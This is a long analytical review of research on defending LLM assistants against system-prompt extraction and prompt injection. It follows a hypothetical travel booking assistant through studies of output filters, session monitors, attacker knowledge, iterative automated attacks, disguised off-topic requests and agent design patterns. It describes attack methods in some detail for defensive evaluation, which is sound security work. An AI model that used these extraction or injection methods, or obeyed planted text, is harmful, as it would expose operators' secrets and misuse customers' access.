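AREA takes about nine minutes of training per prompt on one powerful chip. It leaked almost as little as the methods that replace the prompt, and its usability was more than 33% higher on average. This fits the attention drift explanation but doesn't prove it, because AREA trains the model to give the refusal directly as well as shifting its attention.

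Yang and colleagues also attacked AREA using knowledge of how it worked. Requests they designed against it scored at most 1.34 for leakage, compared with 6 to 7.5 for an undefended application. They then had a language model revise its requests over many rounds. It made limited progress when it could see only the replies, because the replies didn't confirm that the leaked text was genuine. AREA was clearly less effective when the researchers selected the model's best attempts by comparing them with the real prompt. By the ninetieth round, the output was close to the prompt in meaning, though mostly paraphrased. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison, though a paraphrase may be enough for his purposes.

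The travel company probably could not install AREA on its own, because training the soft prompt requires access to the model's weights and the company rents its model through an API. Yang and colleagues designed the defence for the platforms that host applications. Llama 3.1 8B also failed to keep the code secret in the OpenRouter audit, so LeakBench mainly shows how much these defences help a weak model.

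### Checking what leaves the system

A simpler defence checks the assistant's reply instead of the attacker's message. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested this. Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools, so they had a commercial interest in showing that common defences fail.

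The researchers put three invented credentials in a chatbot's system prompt and attacked it with a program that revised its requests based on the replies. The chatbot and the program both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attack assumed no knowledge of the credentials, only a suspicion that the prompt contained some. The program sent ten requests per round for up to 500 rounds. The researchers compared nine set-ups, one with no defence.

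After 25 rounds, most of the defences had leaked only a little, but all five that worked by screening requests or instructing the model eventually failed. Screening incoming messages failed in round 39, plain security rules in round 49, and marking the user's message as data in round 84. Ranking the system prompt above the user lasted until round 247, and repeating the security rules before and after the main prompt lasted until round 277. In each case the attacker made little progress for a long time and then suddenly obtained nearly everything, so a short test would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

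The output filter, ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt, never let a leak through. This held when the researchers ran it three more times alone and three times with all the other defences. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None leaked a credential, since the worst scored 0.10 on their scale and a single credential was worth 0.30. Several weak defences together protected the secrets in that test, which complicates the researchers' conclusion that only the output filter held. However, this was one run, and a longer one might have ended differently.

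The perfect score is also partly due to how the researchers measured leaks. The scoring program counted a leak only if a reply contained one of the credentials, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt, and the filter blocked almost exactly the same things. The researchers acknowledge that both would miss a paraphrase or an encoded credential.

The filter could therefore stop the booking assistant from printing the password to the payments service, though OWASP advises keeping the password out of the prompt in the first place. But the assistant could still explain in its own words when it approves a refund. If the company tightened the filter to block anything that resembled the refund rules, customers with honest questions about refunds would get no answer.

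The researchers also attacked three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 revealed all three credentials within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model was used as both attacker and defender, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker.

### Watching the whole conversation

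An output filter examines one reply at a time, and many input filters examine one message at a time. An attacker can spread an extraction attempt over several messages that each look innocent. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a defence that looks for this pattern.

AdvGuard first checks each message by itself and blocks obvious attempts. It then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same probe creates a cluster of strongly linked messages. When a cluster looks unusual, a second classifier uses the pattern of links to classify it as an attack or a customer rephrasing a question. AdvGuard works without access to the system prompt or the model's replies, so an operator could use it with a rented model.

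In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. Nayan and colleagues also tested it on types of attack they had left out of its training, and it caught almost every attack message and flagged no harmless ones. When they placed it in front of several models and ran two automated attacks that adapted to each response, the attacks extracted exact copies of the prompt in at most 1% of cases and partial copies in at most 9%.

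A false alarm rate of 3.4% would still be awkward for a busy service. Suppose the booking assistant receives 10,000 honest messages a day and 20 from people trying to extract its prompt. AdvGuard would block 340 honest messages along with the 20 attacks, so about 94% of the messages it blocked would be honest. The company could send suspicious conversations to an employee instead of blocking them, but the attacker might get the prompt before the employee reviewed the conversation.

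Nayan and colleagues assume that all of an attacker's messages arrive in one session. They exclude people who work together through several accounts. They also exclude attacks that arrive in documents or tool results, so AdvGuard would not cover the hotel owner's planted text.

The operator also has to stop every attacker, because a single one who extracts the prompt can publish it. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that hold the system prompts of Cursor, Devin and more than 30 other AI products. Later attackers can read a prompt there without sending the assistant any suspicious messages. The company can rewrite its prompt, but much of the old version will probably still apply, because its refund policy won't have changed.

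### Information outside the prompt

Attackers can also learn about separate filters, though these seem easier to hide than the prompt. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) could often tell from an AI agent's responses which guardrail it was using. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) used the answers of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to train imitations of those systems' guardrails. An attacker with a good imitation could practise in private, much as he could with a copy of the underlying model.

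An assistant can also reveal much of what an attacker would want without revealing its system prompt. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, El Yadini (2026) describes an exercise in which testers from the security firm Quarkslab obtained a customer support assistant's tool calls, internal documents and safety classifier output, but never its system prompt. A company that checked only for prompt leaks would have judged that assistant secure.

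## How much knowledge of the system helps an attacker

Hiding an assistant's system prompt makes attacks harder only if informed attackers succeed more often than uninformed ones. Researchers have measured this difference for several kinds of information, and the results range from almost no benefit to more than tripling the success rate. In other experiments, attackers get no extra information but can revise their attempt after each failure, which often helps them more than extra information does.

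### The names of the user and the model

The simplest tests concern names. In the first AgentDojo experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues planted a message in data that an agent running on GPT-4o would read. They varied whether the message addressed its reader in general terms or by a right or wrong name for the user or the model. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a simulated banking agent, also running on GPT-4o. The attacker wanted the agent to email him personal data it had seen while working for the customer.

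| Names in the attacker's message | Success, Debenedetti and colleagues | Success, Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |

Knowing both names raised the success rate by 1.9 percentage points in the first study and 4.1 in the second. A wrong name roughly halved the rate in the first study but lowered it by only about 1.6 points in the second. Perhaps GPT-4o was more likely to ignore a message that seemed meant for someone else.

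An attacker who isn't sure of a name can guess it or leave it out. Suppose the attack works with probability *b* if he leaves the name out, *r* if he uses the right name and *w* if he uses a wrong one. If his guess is right with probability *q*, his overall chance of success is *qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*. Guessing is better than leaving the name out only if:

*q* > (*b* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

In the first study, including a guess at the user's name would have helped only an attacker who was more than about 99% sure of it, a threshold given by (45.8 − 23.2) / (46.1 − 23.2). An attacker who was 95% sure should have left the name out. In the second study the threshold was (12.69 − 11.1) / (15.8 − 11.1), or about 34%, so an attacker choosing between two equally likely names should have guessed. The threshold for the model's name in the second study was about 50%. In the first study, guessing the model's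 name would not have helped at any level of confidence, because even the correct name did slightly worse than no name.

The 99% figure is the more reliable of the two. It depends mainly on the large drop in the attack's success rate when the name is wrong, which 629 test cases are enough to establish. The 0.3-point gain from the right user name amounts to about two cases and could easily be chance, but even if the true gain were 3 points, the threshold would still be 88%. The second study paired 16 user tasks with four attacker's goals. If each of the 64 pairings counted once, one pairing would account for about 1.6 points, which is as large as the measured drop from a wrong name. One more failure with a wrong name would have raised the threshold to about 50%, and one fewer would have made any guess worthwhile.

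Hiding the names does little for an operator, because an attacker who doesn't know them can use a general message and lose only a few points. Convincing the attacker of a wrong name could help much more, at least by the first study's figures, which is an argument for decoys.

These results may not apply to other kinds of information. Both studies used one model from 2024 and a standard form of message. *PolicySniff* (2026), which covers ways of inferring when an agent must ask a person for approval, cautions that the AgentDojo result doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from knowing when approval is required. An attacker could learn from an approval rule which actions will go through unchecked, whereas a name can only make a message more convincing.

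Even in the banking tests, the choice of request mattered more than the names. Alizadeh and colleagues found that asking only for the customer's password failed every time on five of six models. Asking for other personal details without the password succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Knowing what the model refused to hand over would therefore have helped the attacker more than knowing its name. An attacker can learn what a model refuses by buying access to the same model, without finding out anything about the bank.

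### Instructions, policies and defences

Information about how an agent works seems to help an attacker more than names do. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack on simulated coding agents succeeded 20% of the time without the agents' internal prompts and 71% of the time with related, publicly available versions of them.

The result suggests that rewriting a leaked prompt would not help much. But the comparison probably exaggerates how much a prompt helps attackers in general. The researchers designed the attack to use a prompt, so removing the prompt also disabled part of the method. An attacker who expected to have no prompt would have prepared differently.

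Knowing a company's policy seems to help attackers too. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) reports that automated attacks on an airline agent worked substantially less often when the attacker didn't have the airline's policy or didn't analyse it. But much of such a policy is usually public, so the travel company could hide only the parts that its terms and conditions leave out.

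Attackers can also benefit from knowing about the defences. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested various combinations drawn from 13 published defences against indirect prompt injection, using AgentDojo and an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same fixed attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against an undefended agent, 0.4% against one combination of two defences and 0.0% against one combination of four. When the attacks were tailored to the complete set of defences and their running order, they succeeded 8.0% of the time against each of these two combinations.

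The four defences would have been a poor choice for an operator, despite their perfect score in the first results. With them, the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 77.5% with the two defences, and was no safer against informed attackers. The increase to 8.0% does not isolate the effect of the attackers' knowledge, because the tailored attacks were also new. Some of them might have outperformed the old ones even if their designers had known nothing about the defences.

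### The user's task and the assistant's domain

Hofer and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing what the user will ask. In one condition, the attacker knew the exact task and the data the agent would find, and tailored an attack to each case. In the other, the attacker developed general attacks on 18 practice cases and then tried them on the full set of 80. In both conditions, an AI model wrote the attacks and revised them after seeing how the target responded.

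With GPT-5 as both attacker and target, knowing the exact task made almost no difference to the average success rate, which was 4.5% with this knowledge and 4.7% without it. Over four separate attempts, general attacks succeeded at least once on 30% of the cases, compared with about 14% for attacks prepared for a specific task.

One reason may be that the agent already has the information the attacker lacks. Its input includes the customer's request and a description of every tool, so the planted text only has to change the agent's goal. The agent can then work out which tool to use and how to word the call.

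But exact knowledge did help a less capable attacker. Hofer and colleagues repeated the tests with the smaller GPT-5-mini writing the attacks. The table shows the results for two targets, GPT-5 and the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Model writing the attacks | Exact task unknown | Exact task known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 44.6% |
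| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.7% | 4.5% |

When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, knowing the user's task more than tripled the success rate against Qwen3-4B and multiplied it by seven against GPT-5. The better attacker could write attacks general enough to work without knowing the task. Keeping users' tasks secret may therefore hold back unskilled attackers but not skilled ones, and it will become less useful as cheap models get better at writing attacks.

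Knowledge of the domain seemed to matter more than knowledge of the task. The attacker practised on 18 cases from AgentDojo's workspace, banking and Slack domains, and none from travel. On Qwen3-4B, the general attacks worked almost as well in travel as in the other three domains. On GPT-5, they never worked in travel but did work on new combinations of tasks in the other three.

Hofer and colleagues' description of the successful attacks suggests why. Qwen3-4B often followed text that claimed authority, and such a claim can work in any domain. GPT-5 mostly ignored these claims. The attacks that succeeded against it looked like a normal part of the user's task, so they had to suit the kind of work the agent was doing.

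The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from four prepared attacks on 20 travel cases, and travel may just be a difficult domain. Instructions with no special preparation almost never worked there either. Separating the two explanations would have required preparing general attacks on travel cases too and seeing whether those did better.

Even if domain knowledge is useful to an attacker, the travel company can't withhold it. Anyone who visits the website knows that the booking assistant deals with travel, and the hotel owner knows a good deal about how hotel descriptions normally read.

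### The underlying model

Addressing GPT-4o by name didn't help an attacker, but knowing which model an assistant uses could still help him, because he can practise on it. Hofer and colleagues measured what happens when he practises on the wrong model. They developed attacks using Qwen3-4B's weights, then tried the successful ones unchanged on seven other models.

The attacks succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time and those prepared for a specific task succeeded 1.9% of the time. The student who downloads a small open-weight model could therefore learn something useful about an assistant that runs on a larger model from the same family, but probably not about one that runs on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues used only one source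 model, and they note that attacks developed on several models at once might carry over better.

Having the weights also helped less than one might expect. The method used the model's internal calculations to choose which parts of the text to change, but attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded more often when those choices were random (about 33% of the time, compared with about 25%).

Attacks sometimes carry over between unrelated models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, every model failed at least once, and some families of attack often worked across models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were particularly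 likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Hofer and colleagues cite a similar result from a large competition, in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model all failed on closed models.

If this pattern holds generally, hiding a model's identity protects a strong model better than a weak one. Attackers who practised on a weak model would probably fail against a strong one. But if the travel company secretly used a weak model, attackers who practised on a strong one might succeed without learning which model they were facing.

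### Feedback as a substitute for knowledge

An attacker who knows little about a system can often learn what he needs by trial and error. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, the strongest standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's workspace domain. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had not used.

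The new attacks also worked in the other three domains, so the testers did not need detailed knowledge of those domains. This seems to conflict with the failure of Hofer and colleagues' attacks in travel. The results may differ because CAISI attacked an older model, which might have been vulnerable to more general methods, as Qwen3-4B was. CAISI also used human testers, who may have found something that an automated search would miss.

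In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on a larger scale. Most of them work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser agent, and they collected prompt injections from web pages that the agent had read. People had planted most of these on real websites and presumably knew little about the seven agents tested. The researchers first tried each injection unchanged on a copy of a web page. If it failed, a program revised it using a record of what the agent had done and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in all. They repeated this for 1,024 tasks with each agent.

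| Model running the agent | Original injection | After revision | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
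| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The last two columns separate the revised attacks that aimed only to change what the agent told the user from those that aimed to change the state of an application, for example by sending a message. Attacks on application state succeeded less often on every model, and the difference was largest on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The hotel owner who wants the booking assistant to recommend her hotel has an easier kind of goal than someone who wants a payment to go through.

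The program had advantages that a real attacker might lack. It received feedback on where each attempt had gone wrong, including which parts of the goal it had not met, and every new attempt began from the same starting point. Nobody blocked it after repeated failures. A customer of the travel company sees the assistant's replies but not its tool calls, and the hotel owner may not even see the replies.

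### How much comes from repetition alone

A language model can respond differently to the same message each time, so an attacker may eventually succeed by sending it repeatedly. Part of the improvement in *BrowseSafe++* could come from making 64 attempts instead of one, whether or not the program learned from its failures.

It is possible to put a limit on this part. If an attempt works with probability *p*, and repeating it doesn't change that probability, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

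1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In practice *p* varies from task to task, which makes the overall success rate lower than the formula gives for the average *p*. The formula's result is therefore an upper limit on what repetition alone could achieve.

The original injections worked on GPT-5.5 in five of 1,024 tasks (0.49%), so repeating them 64 times would succeed on at most 27% of tasks. The revised attacks succeeded on 65%, so the revisions must have helped. Five successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even if the true rate were twice as high, the limit would be 47%. The revisions must also have helped against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, for which the limit is about 32%.

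For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the limit is 93%, almost exactly what the revised attacks achieved, so we can't tell from these figures whether revising helped. For Claude Sonnet 5 the limit is 73%, far above the actual 31%. Most tasks must have been much harder than average for an attacker, and neither repeating nor revising the attacks overcame that difficulty.

CAISI measured the effect of repetition by trying each attack 25 times, across five attacker's goals such as sending out a security code or running a malicious program. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and 80% of the attacks worked at least once. If every attack had a 57% chance on each attempt, all of them would almost certainly have worked within 25 attempts, so some must have had little or no chance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to open-weight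 models 100 times each with identical wording. By their stricter measure, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once.

Studies disagree about how much feedback adds to this. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that an automated attacker, revising its attempts against agents handling customer records, had a success rate of about 37% after one round, over 85% after three and nearly 100% after ten. Repetition alone could have produced at most 75% after three rounds, so the revisions helped at first. After ten rounds, repetition alone could have produced up to 99%, about the same as the reported rate.

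*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In its tests, an automated attacker tried to get harmful answers from Google's Gemini without a separate monitor noticing. Revising the attack over several rounds worked no better than repeating the first round the same number of times. The attacker still benefited from unlimited attempts, but apparently not from studying its failures.

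The difference may depend on what the attacker can learn from a failure. If a record shows that the agent read the planted text but stopped before sending an email, he knows which step failed. He learns much less from a bare refusal. If this explanation is right, the travel company could make its feedback less useful to attackers by refusing all suspicious requests in the same words, but customers would then find it harder to see what they had done wrong.

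### Separating knowledge from repeated access

None of these experiments directly answers the travel company's question of how much worse an attacker would do without its prompt. Hofer and colleagues varied knowledge of the task, but the attackers who worked without the weights could all practise on the target. In *BrowseSafe++*, every attacker knew the task and the page. *DefenseComposer* treated fixed attacks, informed attacks and attacks revised with feedback as separate settings because they "measure different questions". However, an attacker could have both knowledge and feedback, or neither.

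*PolicySniff* proposes running the same injection procedure on the same deployed systems with and without the information. To separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of feedback, researchers would also have to vary whether the attacker sees the replies, which makes four groups. The table gives invented success rates for each.

| | Writes all attempts in advance | Sees each reply before the next attempt |
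|---|---|---|
| Doesn't have the system prompt | 2% | 60% |
| Has the system prompt | 20% | 65% |

In this example, knowing the prompt raises the success rate by 18 percentage points for an attacker who gets no feedback, but by only 5 for one who does. Hiding it would mainly protect the travel company from people like the hotel owner, who plant text and may never see what happens. A customer in a chat window would learn most of what he needed anyway. If the bottom right figure were 95% instead, the prompt would add 35 points for the customer, perhaps because it helped him understand why each attempt had failed. The company would then have a stronger reason to hide its prompt from people who can use the assistant as often as they like.

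A third row could cover attackers who are given a believable prompt from another company. This would show whether wrong information lowers attack success as much as the wrong names did in AgentDojo, and whether attackers benefit from this company's prompt in particular or from seeing any example of such a prompt.

Every group would need the same number of attempts, because Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks. Their results also depended heavily on how success was defined. One type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when a program checked the answers for certain keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged them against stricter instructions. The test of the booking assistant could avoid this problem by checking whether the payments service had issued a refund.

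The experiment should include both strong and weak attackers, since knowing the task helped GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5. It should also let them choose their own methods. Otherwise it could repeat the problem with the coding agents, where the group without the prompt had to use a method designed for attackers who had it.

The smaller the difference researchers want to detect, the more cases they need. By the usual statistical formula, an experiment would need nearly 11,000 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one for names in AgentDojo (45.8% versus 47.7%). AgentDojo has 629 cases in all. For the same chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for the coding agents' prompts (20% versus 71%), it would need fewer than 20 per group. The travel company could therefore find out with a small experiment whether its prompt gives attackers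 a large advantage, but it could probably never measure a small advantage.

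## Whether a system can be held to its scope when the scope is known

An operator gains little by hiding a limit that holds against people who know it. The booking assistant's £200 cap on refunds and its restriction to travel topics are good test cases. The company can put either limit in the system prompt, train a model to follow it, or enforce it with software outside the model.

### Limits set by instruction

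In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to a narrow job when their system prompts require it. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it should and should not answer, and included a standard refusal, examples and rules for resisting prompt injection.

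They gave each assistant 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a collection of factual multiple-choice exam questions. For a harder version, they had another model rewrite every exam question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping the same answer. The rewriting model worked from a broad description of the assistant's policies, so the disguised questions show what someone who knows the scope can do.

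In English, the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison refused an average of 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 26% of the disguised ones. The table shows three of these models and four closed ones.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
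| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Lei and colleagues combine these figures into one score. If *A* is the share of legitimate questions accepted and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates, the score is:

2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

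An assistant that refused everything or answered everything would score zero. But the score gives plain and disguised questions equal weight, so Llama 3.3 gets 54 out of 100 despite answering about 96% of the disguised ones. The last column is more useful than the score to an operator worried about attackers.

The best closed models did well there, but the researchers found another disguise that got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus 4 model to answer a coding question outside their scope. Letting a model reason before it answered had no consistent effect. The refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 24% to 93% for one Qwen3 model and fell from 17% to 4% for another of similar size.

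Disguised questions also succeeded more often after the model had already answered one. With a human resources assistant, the researchers began each conversation with a disguised question that the model had previously answered, then tried others. Llama 3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral 24B's fell from 93% to 29%.

The researchers tried two remedies, each a short reminder placed after the user's message. One tells the model to set the message aside, focus on its system prompt and then respond. With Llama 3.3, this raised refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely affected legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raised refusals from 37% to 94%, but the share of legitimate questions accepted fell from 97% to 57%. The other reminder tells the model to reduce the message to its shortest form and answer that, which should strip away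 the disguise. With Flash-Lite, this raised refusals only to 71%, but acceptance fell only to 82%. With GPT-5, either reminder raised refusals by about ten percentage points and had little effect on legitimate questions. The researchers didn't design any disguises to beat the reminders, so an attacker who knew about them might do better.

Answering an exam question does no harm in itself, but Lei and colleagues argue that it matters because an assistant that can't recognise an obviously off-topic question can't be trusted with more complicated rules. Later results give this argument mixed support. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on policies about actions, such as who may receive customer records. A simulated user adapted each request to the previous reply, and conversations averaged 14.7 turns. In preliminary results, Llama 3.3 had a prohibited-action rate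 of only 7%, although it had been one of the worst models at staying on topic.

The rate ranged from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 also wrongly refused permitted requests more often than any other model (33%, against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol), so a greater willingness to act does not fully explain its higher rate. Even 2% may be too high for a rule about money. If each conversation independently carried that risk, an attacker would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 conversations.

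Models also break rules when nobody is obviously attacking them. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build customer support agents from a company's documents, then tested those support agents in 15,571 conversations. In most failures, the support agent already had the rule it needed. Every model also failed badly when customers corrected themselves or when the company's documents left a gap in its policy.

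### Limits set by training

An operator that controls its model can train it to refuse unwanted requests. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this on small open-weight models. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples that pair wanted requests with good answers and unwanted requests with a fixed refusal.

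Circuit breakers, a method that other researchers had developed to block dangerous requests, work on the model's internal processing. As a model reads a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called representations. Let *r* be the representation of a request in the original model and *r′* its representation in the model being trained. For wanted requests, training minimises the squared distance between them:

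‖*r* − *r′*‖²

This keeps the model's processing of wanted requests as it was. For unwanted requests, training minimises:

max(0, cos(*r*, *r′*))

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns *r′* away from *r* until the model can no longer produce a normal answer.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Mistral 7B to accept six types of language task, such as summarising news, and to refuse mathematics and programming. They then tested it on types of unwanted request that had not appeared in training. The table also includes a probe, a small separate classifier that uses the model's representations to determine whether to accept a request.

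| Method | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused, types in training | Unwanted requests refused, new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model hardly ever refused a wanted request, but it learned to refuse mathematics and programming without learning to refuse other unwanted requests. Wei and colleagues described the same uneven coverage in safety training. Circuit breakers did better here because the unwanted examples had little variety. When the researchers used examples from more types of task, fine-tuning improved greatly and became the better method. Variety mattered more than quantity, since most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

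Circuit breakers also held up better against adversarial prompts. Yunis and colleagues think this is because the method changes the model's representations throughout a request, while fine-tuning changes them only near the end. But circuit breakers were hard to set up, and training for slightly more or less time could change the results dramatically. The researchers therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe if varied examples are available. The travel company could not use circuit breakers on its rented model, because they require access to the model's internals.

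Later work, such as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), has continued to investigate whether signals inside the model can reliably separate requests an agent should handle from those it should reject or pass on.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, tried to prove a limit on off-topic replies that would hold for every possible prompt. They add a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model proposes a reply *y* to the prompt *x*, and software compares *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that the main model gave the reply, with *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide gives it. For a reply of *N* tokens, the software accepts it only if:

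*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *c*ᴺ*G*(*y*)

The operator chooses *c*. A reply that fails the test never reaches the user, and the system can make up to *T* attempts. The chance that the user sees any particular reply *y* is therefore at most *Tc*ᴺ*G*(*y*). The attacker's prompt doesn't appear in this limit, because the guide never receives it.

Suppose the main model gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. With *c* = 4, the on-topic reply passes because 0.1 is less than 4 × 0.05. The off-topic reply fails because 0.1 is more than 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. With one attempt, no prompt could give the off-topic reply more than a 0.04¹⁰ chance of appearing, or about one in 10¹⁴.

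The guarantee limits the chance of each particular off-topic reply, not the chance of off-topic replies overall. There are vast numbers of possible off-topic replies, and the researchers could check the limit only on a sample. Enforcing the limit also loses some useful answers. On a medical question benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when they limited each sampled off-topic reply to a probability of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

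### Limits set outside the model

Software outside the model can restrict what the assistant does even if an attacker has fooled the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data, so it argues for enforcing policy at the point where the agent acts.

The most basic measure is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend that a booking assistant have no more access than the customer using it. A dishonest customer then can't talk the assistant into showing him anyone else's bookings. But a hotel owner could still plant text that gets the assistant to misuse the current customer's access.

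An operator can narrow the assistant's access further for each task. In AgentDojo's tool filter, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and the software switches off the rest, so an agent that only has to summarise emails can't send any. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter worked because many user tasks only required reading information, while the attacker's goal required changing something.

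In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an assistant needs the booking tool to book a customer's hotel, and an attacker could have it use the same tool to book a different one. The filter also fails when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need. If the agent uses one conversation for several tasks, a planted instruction could take effect later, when the right tool becomes available.

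The 7.5% figure is now mostly of historical interest. *APPA* (2026) excludes AgentDojo from its tests because leading models resist the benchmark's standard attacks without any added defence, though attackers can still write better ones. The 17% figure remains more relevant because it depends on the tasks and tools, not the model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict an agent more thoroughly. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

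| Design | How it restricts the agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | It can't handle requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside data | It can't change its plan because of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task has to divide into independent pieces |
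| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text but has no tools | The planning model can't see the text it is working with |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted data | The program has to anticipate what the task will need |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't respond to details in the message |

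These designs protect the system's choice of actions better than the content it produces. If the booking assistant uses a model without tools to rate hotels, a hotel owner's planted text can't issue a refund, but it can cause that model to give her hotel a high rating. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each description, so her text can't also lower her competitors' ratings.

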